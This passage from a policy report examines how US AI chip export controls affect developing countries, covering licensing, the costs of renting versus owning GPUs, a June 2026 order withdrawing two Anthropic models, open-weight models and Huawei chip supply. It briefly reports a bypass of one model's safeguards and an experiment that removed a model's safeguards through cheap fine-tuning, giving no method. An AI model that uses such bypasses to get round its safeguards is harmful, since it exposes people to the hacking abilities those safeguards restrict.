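These rules may deny the poorest countries little compute. North Korea is under sanctions that would block the chips anyway. In Sudan, Somalia and South Sudan, war and unreliable electricity would stop most data centre projects before anyone applied for a licence. The controls probably matter most in larger and more stable lower-middle-income countries, such as Egypt, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam, where a buyer might order a thousand H100s.

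The 51 countries outside the groups are the best evidence against treating the controls as the main obstacle. Malawi, for example, has faced no licence requirement for ordinary purchases and still has little compute. Something other than licensing must explain why so many countries that are allowed to buy the chips have so few. Comparing the growth of compute since November 2023 in Egypt and Pakistan with that in Nigeria and Bangladesh would help show how much difference licensing makes.

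### Cheap power and expensive money

The most systematic attempt at an explanation is *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), a World Bank working paper by the economist Michael Lokshin. It asks whether developing countries with cheap electricity could sell compute to the rest of the world. In its trade model of 85 countries, the cost of producing compute depends on each country's electricity, hardware and buildings. Distance adds to the cost because it slows responses, and foreign buyers add a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost for using a country they do not trust.

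The countries' production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and its price is much the same everywhere. Cheap electricity can reduce only the remainder. The cheapest producer in the model is Kyrgyzstan, which has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. The developing countries that attract the most investment, Malaysia, India and Brazil, are in the middle of the cost ranking.

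Small frictions can therefore erase a cost advantage. When Lokshin adds the sovereignty premium, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to the rich countries of the OECD. If a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than an American hyperscaler, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the whole difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. He concludes that the constraint on these countries is institutional credibility: enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and "geopolitical alignment with buyers".

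Defenders of the controls can use this result to argue that if investors avoid Kyrgyzstan because they doubt its courts and contracts, abolishing the chip rules would not bring them there. The model also explains why countries without a licence requirement have not attracted large numbers of data centres.

But the same numbers make a licence requirement look more harmful, because they show that a small added cost can be enough to lose a project. In an earlier example in this report, a 5% risk of refusal raised the interest rate on a loan from 8% to about 11%. If the operator's whole cost of capital rose by those 3 points, Lokshin's figures imply an extra cost of about $0.09 per GPU-hour. Electricity costs among the cheapest 20 producers differ by only about $0.07, so a small risk that the US refuses a licence could cancel a country's advantage from cheap power.

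The model cannot show how often this happens. In the model, everyone buys hardware at a world price, which leaves out any cost or delay that a licence adds. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest producer, is in Group D:1, and a critic could say that it has no industry partly because the chips it would buy need American approval. One country's case is not enough to separate the effect of that requirement from other causes.

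Armenia's case shows that a licence requirement need not stop a large project when the politics are favourable. Armenia is an upper-middle-income country but, like Kyrgyzstan, a small former Soviet republic in Group D:1. Lokshin reports that it is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment. That is as many chips as the 2025 rule would have let a middle-tier country import over three years, and considerably more compute if they are newer than the H100. Armenia has moved closer to the United States in recent years, while American officials have accused Kyrgyz companies of helping Russia evade sanctions.

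Alignment and export controls are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations. Lokshin uses "alignment" to mean alignment between a country that sells compute and its foreign customers. But a seller's alignment with the United States also affects whether it can get American chips, and being listed as a diversion risk may make customers trust it less. For Brazil or Malaysia, the controls could do damage through the same frictions that are in the model. For Malawi, which is on no such list, weak finance and unreliable power remain the better explanation.

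The model also concerns exports, which are only one reason to want compute. A university in Bishkek that trains an AI model on Kyrgyz medical records does not need to win the trust of German customers, but it does need money for hardware, which it buys at nearly the same price as a university in Munich. Lokshin cites an earlier World Bank estimate that high-income countries have 77% of the world's colocation capacity, the data-centre space that operators rent to other companies. By his account, most of that gap would remain if the chip controls ended tomorrow.

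### Who gets the chips that China cannot buy

The controls might even help developing countries by leaving more chips for them. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips each year, so an H200 that is not sold to China can be sold elsewhere. If Chinese buyers cannot bid, other buyers should face shorter waits and lower prices.

American policy partly reflects this reasoning, treating chips sent to China as chips that other buyers could have had. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, sellers who want the more favourable review for China must show that the sales will not leave American customers short. The volume of a chip they ship to China also may not exceed half the volume they sell in the United States.

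But the rule protects only American buyers, so China's purchases can still reduce the supply left for countries such as Mexico and Kenya. Suppose Nvidia makes 300,000 of a certain chip in a year and American companies want 180,000. China can then have up to 90,000, which leaves 30,000 for all other countries combined. With no sales to China, 120,000 would be left. By this logic, developing countries had more to gain from the strict policy toward China than from the looser one, provided the extra chips reached them.

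It is doubtful that spare chips would reach developing countries, because sellers have good reasons to offer them to their largest customers first. A hyperscaler orders tens of thousands at a time, can pay early and will order again next year, while a university in Accra might want 64 and need months to raise the money. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that cloud companies were already putting their best hardware in the United States before the controls extended much beyond China, which suggests that extra supply would also go there.

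Physical scarcity is also a poor explanation for the shortage in the poorest countries, because they would need so few chips. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the world about 22 million. If the controls had kept a further 2 million out of China, a little over 2% of those would have given each of the 25 low-income countries 1,700. Even with enough chips available, these countries would still need money to buy them, somewhere with power to run them and a seller willing to take a small order.

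Any drop in prices from the controls would probably be small compared with ordinary progress in chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's release prices double about every five years while 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years, so a dollar buys twice as much performance after about two years. Removing a tenth of the demand would probably help a poor buyer less than waiting for the next generation. Over a longer period, the controls could even raise prices, because a chipmaker that expects to lose Chinese customers may book less factory capacity.

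The US government also has a financial reason to allow some Chinese orders. Baker McKenzie explains that President Trump agreed to allow H200 exports to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, which the government collects through a tariff when the chips pass through the United States. It collects nothing on an order shipped directly from Taiwan to Nairobi. If H200s become more expensive or slower to arrive in Nairobi and Mexico City as Chinese orders grow, that would be good evidence that developing countries compete with China for the same chips. If prices and delivery times don't change, hyperscalers were probably already buying the spare chips.

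## Whether rented compute can replace owned chips

Defenders of the controls say that poor buyers, who would wait longest for Nvidia's chips, may not need to buy them because they can rent them instead. A researcher in Nairobi or Dhaka can open an account with a cloud company, rent an H100 in Virginia or Frankfurt and start work the same day. The researcher needs no building, power plant or import licence, and pays only while using the chip.

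US law leaves nearly all compute rental unrestricted. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the November 2026 rule narrows, but does not abandon, the Commerce Department's old position that renting out compute is not an export. The new licence requirement covers large volumes of compute for companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Renting also offers a way around the harshest part of the rules. American officials would probably refuse to let a hospital in Kinshasa import one H100, but the hospital could rent several hundred abroad before reaching the threshold of about 760, provided no separate sanctions applied.

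### Rent against purchase

In early November 2026, the median listed price to rent an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 with a reservation, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026). An A100 cost $1.94 and an RTX 4090 gaming card $0.48. Prices vary widely by seller. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI research assistant, found H100s at about $2–3.50 an hour from specialist clouds in September and $7–11 from the largest cloud providers.

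A new server with eight H100s typically costs about $285,000, according to CloudZero (2026), which sells cloud cost-tracking software. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how AI companies bill their customers, uses the same price to model the full cost of owning one. It adds 18% for networking and storage, spreads the total over five years at 9.33% interest, and includes maintenance and rented space. On those assumptions, the server costs about $119,000 a year before electricity, whether or not anyone uses it. Electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour adds roughly 20 cents for each hour a GPU is busy.

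| One year with eight H100s | Busy 70% of the time | Busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours of work | 49,056 | 7,008 |
| Cost of renting at $3.92 an hour | $192,000 | $27,000 |
| Cost of owning | $129,000 | $121,000 |

At these prices, renting and buying cost the same when the chips are busy about 46% of the time. A laboratory that needs its chips for 17 hours a week therefore saves more than three-quarters of the cost by renting, while a busy national computing centre saves a third by buying. The break-even point rises to 55% if the buyer pays 10 percentage points more for capital, the gap Lokshin used for local operators. It falls to 25% if the customer can rent only from a hyperscaler at $7 an hour.

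CloudZero calculates that a used eight-GPU server, at about $168,000, pays for itself in seven months at full use and about two years at 30% use, excluding running costs. With the paper's allowances for space, maintenance and power, the payback period at 30% use is more than three years, by which time the chips would be old.

The case for renting is even stronger for a single large training run. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $11 million to rent at the on-demand price. Buying enough H100s to finish the same run in 90 days would cost Mexico the $55 million calculated earlier. Mexico would keep the chips, but it would need plenty of other uses for them to justify the extra cost.

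The low price is only useful if there are chips to rent. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The typical price of a one-year contract rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.00–2.70 in March 2026, and such contracts usually require a quarter of the money in advance. By November, sellers marked only 30% of the H100 offers in Sarı's index as available, though for many offers the stock was unknown. Someone who wants a single GPU for a weekend will probably find one, but a ministry that wants a thousand for three months has to compete with AI companies that sign for years.

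### Local incomes and foreign currency

Renting an H100 for 34 hours, long enough for the earlier example of fine-tuning, would cost $133 in either Nairobi or Boston. That is about three weeks of average income in Kenya and roughly half a day's in the United States. A funded laboratory in Nairobi can afford this once, but research usually takes dozens of attempts, most of which fail.

Cloud companies also tend to charge in dollars. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for testing AI in Africa, cites research showing that currency swings add to the cost. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the price of a dollar in Nigerian naira roughly tripled, so a team with a fixed grant in naira would have lost about two-thirds of its computing time. Some Nigerian banks had already stopped customers from using naira cards for foreign payments. Someone who buys a server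 also pays in dollars, and pays far more up front, but a later fall in the currency does not raise the price of a server they have already bought.

The same paper repeats a 2024 estimate by the UN Development Programme that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. Cloud companies were already renting out H100s by then, so the availability of rentals alone had not solved the problem. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most used hardware that their institution already owned. The sample is small and was recruited partly by word of mouth, but it suggests that researchers rarely use the rental option that defenders of the controls point to.

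Richer researchers can often use compute for free, without renting or buying it. The system in *AquiLLM*, for example, ran on a grant-funded American academic allocation, with no cloud bill. Comparing renting with buying in Kenya therefore misses part of the divide, because a Kenyan researcher's competitors may not have to do either.

The reply is much stronger for people who want to use a finished model. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, compared the cost of an AI answer with that of loading one web page from a search, including mobile data. Loading a thousand pages cost $2.41. A thousand AI answers cost $30.70 in early 2022, but falling model prices later cut that to roughly 30 cents, about an eighth of the cost of the web pages. AI answers also use little data, which matters where mobile internet is expensive. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence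 Divide in Africa* (2026) cites a World Bank finding that one gigabyte cost about 5% of average monthly income across the continent in 2023. For the teachers, who owns the chips and where they are located make almost no difference to the cost.

### Distance, outages and data laws

A signal from Nairobi to Virginia, some 12,000 kilometres away, needs at least 0.12 seconds to go there and back, because light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. Real cables take longer routes, which adds to the delay. The delay makes no noticeable difference to training a model and hardly any to reading a chatbot's answer, because the model takes longer than that to write a sentence. It is a real problem for live speech translation or for controlling a machine. Chips in Johannesburg, about a quarter as far from Nairobi, would remove most of the delay.

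Large files take longer and cost more to upload. A hospital with 100,000 X-rays of 10 megabytes each has a terabyte to upload, which takes nearly five days at 20 megabits a second. At Sierra Leone's mobile price of about a dollar per gigabyte, the upload would also cost about $1,000, several times the cost of the fine-tuning run above.

Rented compute also depends on internet connections, which can fail. In May 2024 damage to two undersea cables disrupted the internet across much of East Africa. That July, Bangladesh's government shut down the internet for about five days during protests. A clinic in Dhaka that relied on chips in Singapore would have lost access to them through no fault of the cloud company or the United States, although a training run abroad would have continued. But a server in the clinic's own basement depends on local power. Kenya had several nationwide blackouts in 2023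 and 2024, and a foreign data centre with backup generators may well work on more days of the year than a local one without them. Local hardware is more reliable only if the buyer also pays for reliable power.

Some data cannot legally leave the country, or can leave only under certain conditions. Indonesia generally requires public bodies to keep their systems and data inside its borders, so a ministry there usually has to find chips in Indonesia. Kenya's 2021 regulations are looser. An organization that handles patients' data for basic health care must either process it in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there, so a Kenyan hospital can rent chips in Frankfurt if it also stores the records at home.

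Renting from an American company's data centre in Jakarta would meet the Indonesian requirement, but it would not give Indonesia sole authority over the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. A local data centre with a foreign owner therefore only partly serves governments that keep data at home because they fear foreign access.

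### What stays with the owner

The critics' deeper worry is that a country that only rents never builds anything. In the cost model above, a busy server costs its owner $129,000 a year. About $42,000 of that pays for space, maintenance and electricity, which an owner in Nairobi buys locally, so at most $87,000 goes abroad, for hardware and interest. Renting the same amount of computing from a foreign cloud sends $192,000 abroad. With light use, renting costs only $27,000, so a country that buys chips and barely uses them sends more money abroad than one that rents.

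Governments can tax some of the rent paid for foreign compute, as Kenya does by charging 16% VAT on digital services from abroad. They generally cannot tax the foreign provider's profit, which is taxable where the company earns or declares it.

Renting compute teaches some skills. A team that fine-tunes a model on rented H100s learns to prepare data, spread work across chips and find out why a run failed, on better hardware than it could buy. The team does not learn to run a data centre's power, cooling and networks. Those skills matter much more to a country that wants to sell compute than to one that wants a crop-disease model.

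Owning chips also gives a country less independence than it might seem to. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually American. According to the index, a country that builds its own data centres to escape American clouds mostly shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. An owner still needs replacement chips and software updates, and has little more bargaining power over them than a renter does.

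An owner's existing chips keep working during a dispute. A renter, however, can lose access as soon as the provider, or a government with power over the provider, decides to end it, as the United States showed in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it turned the models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

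The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which are meant to keep users from reaching the powerful hacking abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would unlock similar abilities in competing models that faced no such order. Kahn also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China but keep the best models from Britain.

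The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. The first outside organizations to regain access were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious use. The department kept the right to restore the restrictions.

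The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June letter as a break with the department's old position on remote access, because the letter treated access to a running model as requiring an export licence. Officials could try to use the same theory to require licences for access to rented chips. It is uncertain whether the theory is lawful. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be unnecessary if the department already had authority over remote access. The November 2026 rule was more cautious and required licences for the hardware that goes into certain data centres, rather than for renting it.

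Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at the University of Surrey in Britain, think the order showed that a government can withdraw a model overnight, without published criteria and without sparing its allies, usually leaving customers with no claim under their contracts. They think other companies will probably face the same power and later administrations will probably use it, since the government has also arranged to review new models before release. They add that buying access through the big cloud platforms gave customers no protection. The order bound Anthropic, so these customers lost its models at the same moment as those who bought directly.

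They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and that possibility led Europe, which could afford it, to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The same fear gives Bangladesh a reason to hold something in reserve, but it cannot build its own version of Fable or realistically replace what it might lose.

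But the order gives critics only limited evidence about rented compute, because it concerned two models from one company and every rented H100 kept running. A team in Nairobi running an open-weight model on a rented chip would have been unaffected. Sarı's index covers 75 companies that rent out chips, including some outside the United States, such as Germany's IONOS. Cutting a country off from all of them would take far more than a letter to one supplier, although most depend on Nvidia and would want to stay on good terms with Washington.

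The order also did not single out developing countries. It affected users in France, Britain and the United States as much as those in Kenya, and access to Fable returned everywhere on the same day. The selective return of Mythos is a more worrying precedent for poorer states, because if officials restore access one trusted partner at a time, a ministry in Dhaka is unlikely to be among the first to regain it.

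Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalizing from a single case, which may turn out to be an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. It is reasonable to plan for a repeat without expecting one every year. A researcher could save copies of a half-trained model with a second provider. A hospital that uses AI in its daily work needs a backup it can switch to within hours.

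### American and local clouds in the five countries

The November 2026 rule makes American cloud companies more important in the places where a local alternative was most likely to grow. Its licence requirement for the five listed countries exempts American-owned companies, so an American buyer can receive chips while its Brazilian competitor waits for a licence decision.

For a local cloud company, waiting for an export licence can be worse than the paperwork. Suppose a bank in São Paulo wants 200 H100s by March. Microsoft can promise a date as soon as it has the chips, but a local company can promise one only if it already has spare hardware or is willing to risk the licence not arriving in time. The bank may choose Microsoft even if the local offer is cheaper, and after it has moved its data and trained its staff, it will probably stay.

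The exemption also changes which businesses are viable for local companies. A Malaysian company can still own the building and sell power to an American tenant, because the chips go to the tenant. It is harder for that company to own the chips and rent them out itself, a business in which it would deal with customers directly and learn to run AI systems. A Brazilian cloud company could also escape the licence requirement if an American company bought it, which gives successful local firms a reason to sell themselves to foreigners.

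Local customers may lose less than local cloud companies, because customers can still rent controlled chips close to home. Both hyperscalers and cheaper American specialists qualify as sellers, so a customer in Jakarta need not pay $7 an hour. But an American provider is now the easiest source of new advanced chips for an Indonesian ministry that has to keep its data in the country. If Washington restricted access to rented compute, American providers would be the first it ordered to comply.

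The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule does not explain the exemption. The obvious defence is that American owners are easier to hold to account. Their executives live within reach of American prosecutors, courts can demand their records, and a company with billions of dollars in government contracts has a lot to lose from a smuggling charge. It also makes sense for the bureau's few investigators to focus on buyers they know less well. Exempt American companies must still follow the separate rule on large Chinese customers, which covers data centres everywhere, whoever owns them.

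This defence holds on average, but it does not show that every American buyer is safer than every foreign one. The largest smuggling prosecution so far concerns people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker. That case involves a seller, and hyperscalers have less opportunity to lose track of their chips because they use them themselves. Nationality is still a crude proxy for good behaviour. If accountability is the reason for the exemption, a Brazilian company should also qualify if it counts its chips every month, lets inspectors in and puts up money it would forfeit for any that go missing. Under the rule, such a company can only apply for an ordinary licence. Until that changes, Brazilian firms have grounds to suspect that the exemption protects American business as well as American security.

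The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. The most useful numbers would be how long local cloud companies wait for licences and the American share of new GPU capacity in São Paulo and Johor a year from now.

### Open-weight models on local hardware

A country can download an open-weight model and run it on a few chips of its own, instead of renting all its compute or building a data centre. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that this is one of the main ways for poorer countries to use AI on their own terms, because someone else has already paid for the training.

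Developers can run a model on modest hardware by storing each parameter in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good laptop. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on a gaming card such as the RTX 4090. Quantization reduces the model's quality somewhat, but usually not much at 4 bits.

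Larger models cost more, but a public hospital could still afford them. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, at $15,000, the price of a single A100. The chip would produce about 190 tokens a second, or 120 million a month in office hours alone, enough for 60,000 patient summaries of 2,000 tokens each. Patient records could stay in the building, the model would keep working if an internet cable were cut, and no foreign government could switch it off. But a hospital in Egypt or Brazil needs a licence for an A100, though probably not for the gaming card.

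The best open models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. Eight H100 servers, which hold 64 chips, would cost about $2.3 million, and renting the same number of chips around the clock would cost $2.2 million a year. Few low-income countries would buy that much hardware for one model. Most would rent it, which would bring back the dependence that the open model was supposed to remove.

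Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running models, with enough capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. They advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, to store an open model's files domestically, and to practise switching to that model. A domestic copy matters because a website that distributes models can also close. Even tens of millions of dollars is a large sum for Malawi, so a few servers shared among its universities and hospitals would be a more realistic start.

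Gomes accepts that open weights also create a security risk, since anyone who can adapt a model can remove its safeguards. In one experiment he cites, removing them took ten training examples and less than 20 cents. This worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could fine-tune, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented it.

Some jobs need a better fallback than others. A two-year-old model can still summarize a patient's history or translate a letter, but defending a power grid against hackers may require a model much closer to the best. In a joint British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A ministry that relied on an open model to find weaknesses in its own systems would probably miss some that an attacker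 with a better model could find.

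## Whether restriction sends developing countries to Chinese suppliers

Kimi K3 and many of the other open-weight models that a poorer country might fall back on are Chinese. American technology companies and some foreign-policy analysts see this as a warning that countries unable to count on American technology will buy from China. They argue that broad controls therefore hurt developing countries and defeat their own purpose.

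### The market-share argument

Winter-Levy (2024) calls the policy that follows from this view a "strategy of diffusion", in which the United States sells its AI abroad as fast as possible. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, apply the idea to developing countries, arguing that China can win customers without the best chips or models because a school or a ministry only needs something good enough. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud companies typically charge 20–40% less than American ones, and Chinese banks often accept borrowers that Western lenders consider too risky. A government that has moved its records to one company's cloud and trained its staff to use it will find it expensive to leave, so the first supplier may keep its business for many years.

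Microsoft made a similar argument in February 2025, when it asked the Trump administration to loosen the diffusion rule. Combs reports in *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions for UAE, Saudi Arabia* that the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the rule would "give China a strategic advantage" in spreading its AI, much as it had spread its 5G mobile networks. Smith added that customers in middle-tier countries were no longer confident that Microsoft could sell them the capacity they would need.

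Microsoft rents out computing power in those countries, so it had reason to want the limits lifted whether or not China stood to gain. Nvidia, which also attacked the rule, sells the chips. The prediction could still be right, but the companies did not supply the evidence it needs. Only two of the nine middle-tier countries that Combs gives as examples, India and Indonesia, are developing countries.

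Chatham House, which does not sell chips, reaches a narrower conclusion. It argues that countries now compete to use AI widely as well as to build the best model, and that erratic American policy gives middle powers a reason to spread their digital infrastructure among several suppliers. But it recommends that they do this with like-minded states, and it does not predict that developing countries will turn to China.

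Advocates of American market share and development critics agree that broad restrictions hurt countries that have done nothing wrong, but they define success differently. If a Kenyan ministry buys Huawei servers that work well, development critics see the gap in computing power narrowing, while market-share advocates see a lost customer. Lu and Winter-Levy would concentrate American support on a few large markets, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which is a low-income country. They also see it as an advantage that the supplier of the world's compute can cut off adversaries, whereas Kumar sees that power as the problem.

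The November 2026 rule has widened the disagreement between the two positions. Its exemption for American companies addresses much of Microsoft's earlier complaint, but it leaves local cloud companies in Brazil and Malaysia with the strongest reason to consider Chinese chips.

### Plans to sell Chinese chips abroad

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Reports of sales outside China go back to May 2025, when a Malaysian minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to deploy Ascend chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the government was playing this down within days. Two months later, Huawei was offering an older chip, the Ascend 910B, to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It was offering quantities in the low thousands and had not completed any deals, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges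 Nvidia in global AI chip market*. A 910B does about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as an Nvidia H100, so 3,000 would equal roughly 1,000 H100s.

The reports from 2026 also mostly describe plans. In June Huawei was considering Latin America for its Ascend chips, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. By September it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Egypt fits the market-share argument well because it is a lower-middle-income country whose buyers have needed American licences since 2023.

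Malaysia came closest to a large purchase. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) describes a government leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, but Malaysia had signed nothing. The United States had not yet listed Malaysia as a diversion risk, so the November rule cannot explain the interest. However, a report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) shows that the Commerce Department had drafted a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, so Malaysian officials may have expected restrictions.

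On 30 November 2026, Huawei's cloud division began renting out its newer Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei gave no volumes. If the chips stay in China, a customer in Cairo can rent more compute, but Egypt gains no data centre.

Huawei has not published a total for the chips it has sent abroad. In September it announced that it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips together, to over 370 customers, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) notes that the company did not break the shipments down. The public evidence therefore supports an estimate of at most thousands of exported chips, and even that assumes some of the offers led to sales.

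### How many chips Huawei can spare

Epoch AI has estimated what Huawei and Nvidia will each produce in 2026 and compared their leading chips:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined compute in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
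| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result even though it assumed, more generously, that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026. It calculated that the figure would fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production again, because Nvidia is growing faster.

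Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Export controls cut Huawei off from the leading suppliers, which are South Korean and American. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 910C chip used processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

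Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can make. In September Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company had no plans to expand broadly abroad because it could not yet meet demand at home. Shqipmedia's *Lufta e çipave IA/ Huawei kufizon shitjet jashtë Kinës, kërkesa tejkalon prodhimin* (2026), an Albanian account of a Reuters report, adds that Huawei still supplies some foreign markets in limited quantities. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C, the chip Malaysia was considering, had sold out in China by August. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

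Scarcity has also raised prices. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months. The Straits Times puts one increase at 60%. Even at the assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT provides less than a third as much 4-bit computing power per dollar as the B300. The two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more than computing power when a model is writing an answer, because the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token. A hospital that only wants to run a model would therefore lose less by buying the Chinese chip than a laboratory that wants to train one. Both would have to work with Huawei's less mature software.

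The comparison with 5G is therefore weak for now. Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell, often for less than its competitors charged, while its AI chips are scarce and getting more expensive. The November 2026 rule gives a cloud company in Johor more reason to buy from Huawei, but it may also make Huawei's chips scarcer, because Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia chips overseas need more domestic ones. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*, report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

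A country that bought from Huawei would still be subject to American rules. The Trump administration warned in 2025 that using Huawei's 910C chip anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. It claims this authority on much the same grounds as its control of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. According to Stan, no government had openly defied the warning by September 2026.

The market-share argument is stronger over a longer period. According to Huxiu, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its near-exclusion from China's data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers. A protected home market gives Huawei money and experience that it could later use to compete in Egypt or Brazil. But this advantage comes mainly from the controls on China, which would remain even if the United States dropped every licence requirement for developing countries. The effect may also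 take years to appear, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips, because copying a model doesn't require a factory. The RAND study *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) used estimated web traffic from 135 countries to compare visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Before January 2025, hardly anyone outside China and Hong Kong used the Chinese services. DeepSeek then released its R1 model, and the Chinese share of worldwide visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months.

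Chinese services had lost much of that gain by August 2025, when their share was about 6% and American services had 93%. But over the first eight months of the year, Chinese services took more than a tenth of visits in 30 countries and more than a fifth in 11. In Yemen their share rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3% in 2025.

Poorer countries tended to adopt Chinese models more, but the link is weak. Wang and Siler-Evans found a correlation of −0.25 between a country's income per person and Chinese models' share of use there after R1, so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries (0.25² ≈ 0.06). The link held when they controlled for political systems and earlier use.

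The researchers did not test whether export controls contributed, but their data make it unlikely that chip controls caused the general rise. DeepSeek released R1 five days after the Commerce Department published the diffusion rule, which never took effect. People also don't need their own AI chips to use a chatbot. The share of Chinese services rose in every country in the data, including the United States, where users face no export controls and the share went from 0.4% to 4.4%.

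Controls might still explain part of the larger rise in some countries. Comparing Egypt and Pakistan with Nigeria and Bangladesh would also be a fair test of this. A wider comparison would have to exclude countries where American companies withhold their services for other reasons. Russia, for example, saw one of the largest increases, but OpenAI withheld ChatGPT there for reasons unrelated to chips.

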